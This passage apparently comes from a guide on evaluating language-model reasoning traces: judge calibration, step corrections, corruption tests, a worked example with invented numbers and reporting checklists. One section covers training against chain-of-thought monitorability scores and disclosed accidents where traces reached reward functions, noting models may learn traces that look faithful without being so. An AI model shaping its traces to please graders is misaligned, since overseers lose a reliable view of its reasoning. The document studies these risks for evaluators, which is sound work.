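A judge model needs checking against people, separately for each model under test. Suppose the judge flags a share f of all traces as invalid. People mark a sample and find that the judge flags a share d of the traces that are really invalid and wrongly flags a share w of the valid ones. The true share of invalid traces is then approximately

(f − w) / (d − w)

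Suppose the judge flags 34% of a model's traces (f), catches 90% of the invalid ones (d) and wrongly flags 10% of the valid ones (w). Then about 30% of the traces are invalid. Suppose the judge also flags 34% of another model's traces and catches 90% of the invalid ones, but wrongly flags 20% of the valid ones because this model writes so tersely. Then only 20% of its traces are invalid. The second model has a third fewer invalid traces than the first, even though the judge flags the same share of both models' traces.

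The agreement figure also needs to be compared with chance. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate reasoning from 1 to 5, and 78% of its ratings were within one point of a human rating. Two graders who picked ratings at random would be that close 52% of the time. The correlation of 0.73 between the model's ratings and the human ratings is more reassuring. However, the model was given the correct answer, so its ratings were not blind.

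### Correcting an agent's step

If correcting a suspected mistake raises an agent's success rate in restarted runs, the correction helps. Boman cautions that the corrected part may not have been the only cause, because changing one stage of a process also changes everything after it.

Correcting a mistake can also leave the success rate unchanged even though the mistake mattered. Suppose the library agent misreads the number of loans and later enters the wrong delivery address, and either mistake ruins the order. Correcting only the number or only the address gives 0% success, while correcting both gives 90%. An evaluator who tried the corrections one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mistake mattered, so runs with several suspected errors also need to be tested with corrections combined.

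Nwadike and colleagues also suggest replaying tool calls to compare what an agent reports with what its tools return. This works for reading a file that has not changed, but a repeated search may return different results, and a repeated order may buy the item again. The evaluator needs saved results or a simulated environment for searches and orders.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Models with the same accuracy can differ a good deal in the quality of their reasoning. Pathak and colleagues compared nine open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Two of them, a DeepSeek model distilled from R1 and Qwen2.5-Math, both got 63.6% on MATH-500, but the DeepSeek model scored 94.0 out of 100 for reasoning quality and Qwen2.5-Math scored 77.5. The quality scores cover only the tenth of each model's traces in which it was most confident. They include a rating for faithfulness, but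 a judge that reads only the text can't establish whether a trace is faithful, so the scores are closer to a measure of validity.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how such differences could affect a choice. Models A and B answer 100 new questions, eight times each with a trace. Each model gets 640 of its 800 answers right, or 80%, and each gets 80 of its 100 first attempts right. Graders mark the traces from those first attempts without knowing the results. The evaluator also collects direct answers, and runs the corruption test on 60 questions that both models answer correctly from a correct trace and from a reworded version of it.

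| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the first attempt with a trace | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers with valid steps | 76 | 56 |
| Right answers without a trace | 62 | 74 |
| Right direct answers overturned by the trace | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong direct answers corrected by the trace | 22 | 20 |
| Right direct answers lost when the model answers directly again | 3 | 4 |
| Errors followed after corruption, out of 60 | 30 | 6 |
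| Average collision index | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Right answers after a vote over eight samples | 76 | 90 |

The trace corrects more answers than it overturns in both models. It raises A from 62 right answers to 80 (22 corrected, 4 overturned) and B from 74 to 80 (20 corrected, 14 overturned). When A answers directly a second time, it gets three of its originally right answers wrong, so chance could explain nearly all of its four overturned answers. Chance would explain only about four of B's 14, so B's traces seem to cause errors on some questions. Its developer might improve accuracy by finding out which ones.

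The collision index, which measures how often wrong answers to the same question match, comes from the eight samples.

| Pattern over eight samples | Questions for A | Questions for B | Collision index | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 76 | 70 | – | Right |
| Two right, six with the same wrong answer | 16 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| Four right, four different wrong answers | 0 | 20 | 0 | Right |
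| None right, two wrong answers given four times each | 8 | 10 | 0.43 | Wrong |

The average index is (16 × 1 + 8 × 0.43) / 24 = 0.81 for A and (20 × 0 + 10 × 0.43) / 30 = 0.14 for B. Voting therefore lowers A's accuracy to 76% and raises B's to 90%, although single samples from the two models are equally accurate.

A buyer who can afford eight samples per question and needs only the answers should choose B. A teacher should choose A, because 95% of its right answers have valid steps, compared with 70% of B's. Someone who needs a single answer that is easy to check can choose the cheaper model, and B without a trace might be good enough at 74%.

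Which model the corruption test favours depends on the intended use. If the models will work from notes that may contain mistakes, B is safer because it follows 10% of the planted errors, while A follows 50%. If users will correct steps and expect the answer to change, A is the better choice, though its answer would still often fail to change. B's low rate could mean that it repairs errors or that it makes little use of the supplied steps. The irrelevant trace helps to separate these explanations. If B does as well with that trace, which is about train tickets, as with a correct one, it is probably not using the steps.

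### When the score becomes a training target

A developer whose model's traces score badly will be tempted to train on the score, which then stops being independent evidence. Fu and colleagues deliberately trained on such a score using reinforcement learning. The model earned 4 points if its answer matched the behaviour that some added information encouraged and a monitor could tell from the trace that the model had relied on that information. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true. They state that the resulting gains in monitorability scores do not establish greater faithfulness. The test questions were new but used the same broad kinds of added information as the training, so disclosure might not extend to other kinds.

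Traces can also end up in training by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI disclosed similar accidents in May 2026, affecting models such as GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough training pressure on traces would cause one. It still aims not to grade traces. Redwood Research replied in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence is also compatible with serious damage. Access to the traces might have changed the grader's rewards too little for OpenAI to detect, but enough to change what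 the model learned to write.

Evaluators can protect a test by withholding some of its questions, hints and judge prompts from developers, and by asking whether any grader had access to the model's reasoning traces during training. A developer who wants better explanations can reward a separate solution written for the user, which affects the raw trace only indirectly.

### Valid reasoning that looks wrong

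Marking can penalize reasoning that is sound but unexpected. On the library question, a model might write, "It lends 15 and receives 30, so it gains 15. 72 + 15 = 87." This shortcut is valid, but it ends with the same sum as the lucky guess that forgets the loan and takes the donation to be 15 books. A judge that compares steps with a reference solution might reject both. If the score feeds back into training, the model will learn to avoid the shortcut.

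An altered question can distinguish the shortcut from the lucky method. If the donation becomes three times the number lent, the shortcut gives a gain of 30 and the correct total of 102, while the lucky method still gives 87. Changing the number of loans would not help, because the two mistakes in the lucky method cancel out for any number.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tests traces in a similar way, treating each one as a program that should also work on an altered question. Applying a correct trace to the new question gave the right answer 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a wrong trace. But the test rejected 45.5% of correct traces, so graders should reread a trace that fails rather than penalize it automatically. Graders also need a label for steps they can't verify, so they don't have to count an unfamiliar method as an error. The sample used to check the judge should include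 some unusual solutions that experts have accepted.

### What to report

Another researcher needs the following details to interpret the results or repeat the test.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Trace | Whether it is raw or summarised, the exact model version, the thinking setting and any access to tools |
| Length limit | The maximum number of tokens, the share of traces that reached it, and accuracy at several limits |
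| Samples | The number per question and condition, the sampling settings, and the rule for leaving out questions |
| Judge | The model version, the full prompt, what information it saw, and its agreement with people for each label and each tested model |
| Uncertainty | A range for every score and for every difference between models |
| Cost | Tokens, calls to the judge model and hours of human marking |

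Accuracy at several length limits is more informative than the average length of a trace. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models divide their tokens differently among solving, checking and wandering, so token counts are not directly comparable as a measure of quality. Nwadike and colleagues propose averaging accuracy over the limits. A model that gets 40%, 70% and 80% with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens averages 63%, while one that gets 70%, 75% and 80% averages 75%. The average depends on the limits chosen, so evaluators should also report the accuracy at each limit.

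Repeated samples narrow the uncertainty less than their number suggests. In the invented example, the formula for effective votes counts each set of eight answers as about 1.2 independent ones for A and 1.4 for B, so the 800 answers from each model count as only about 120 for A and 138 for B. The 95% range for the difference in accuracy is about 10 points either way, so even the claim that the two models are equally accurate is quite uncertain. A paired analysis might narrow the range, since both models answered the same questions. Adding questions would narrow it far more than adding samples. The 25-point difference in valid steps has a range of about 11 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

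Running all five conditions eight times on 100 questions takes 8,000 runs for two models. Most of these runs need little compute if the model has to answer immediately after the supplied text. Human marking may well cost more than the runs. At five minutes per trace, marking the 160 correct first attempts takes one grader over 13 hours, and takes three graders 40 hours in total if each marks every trace. Publishing the marked traces saves other researchers this work but also makes the traces available as training data, so an evaluator who plans to reuse the test should hold some back.
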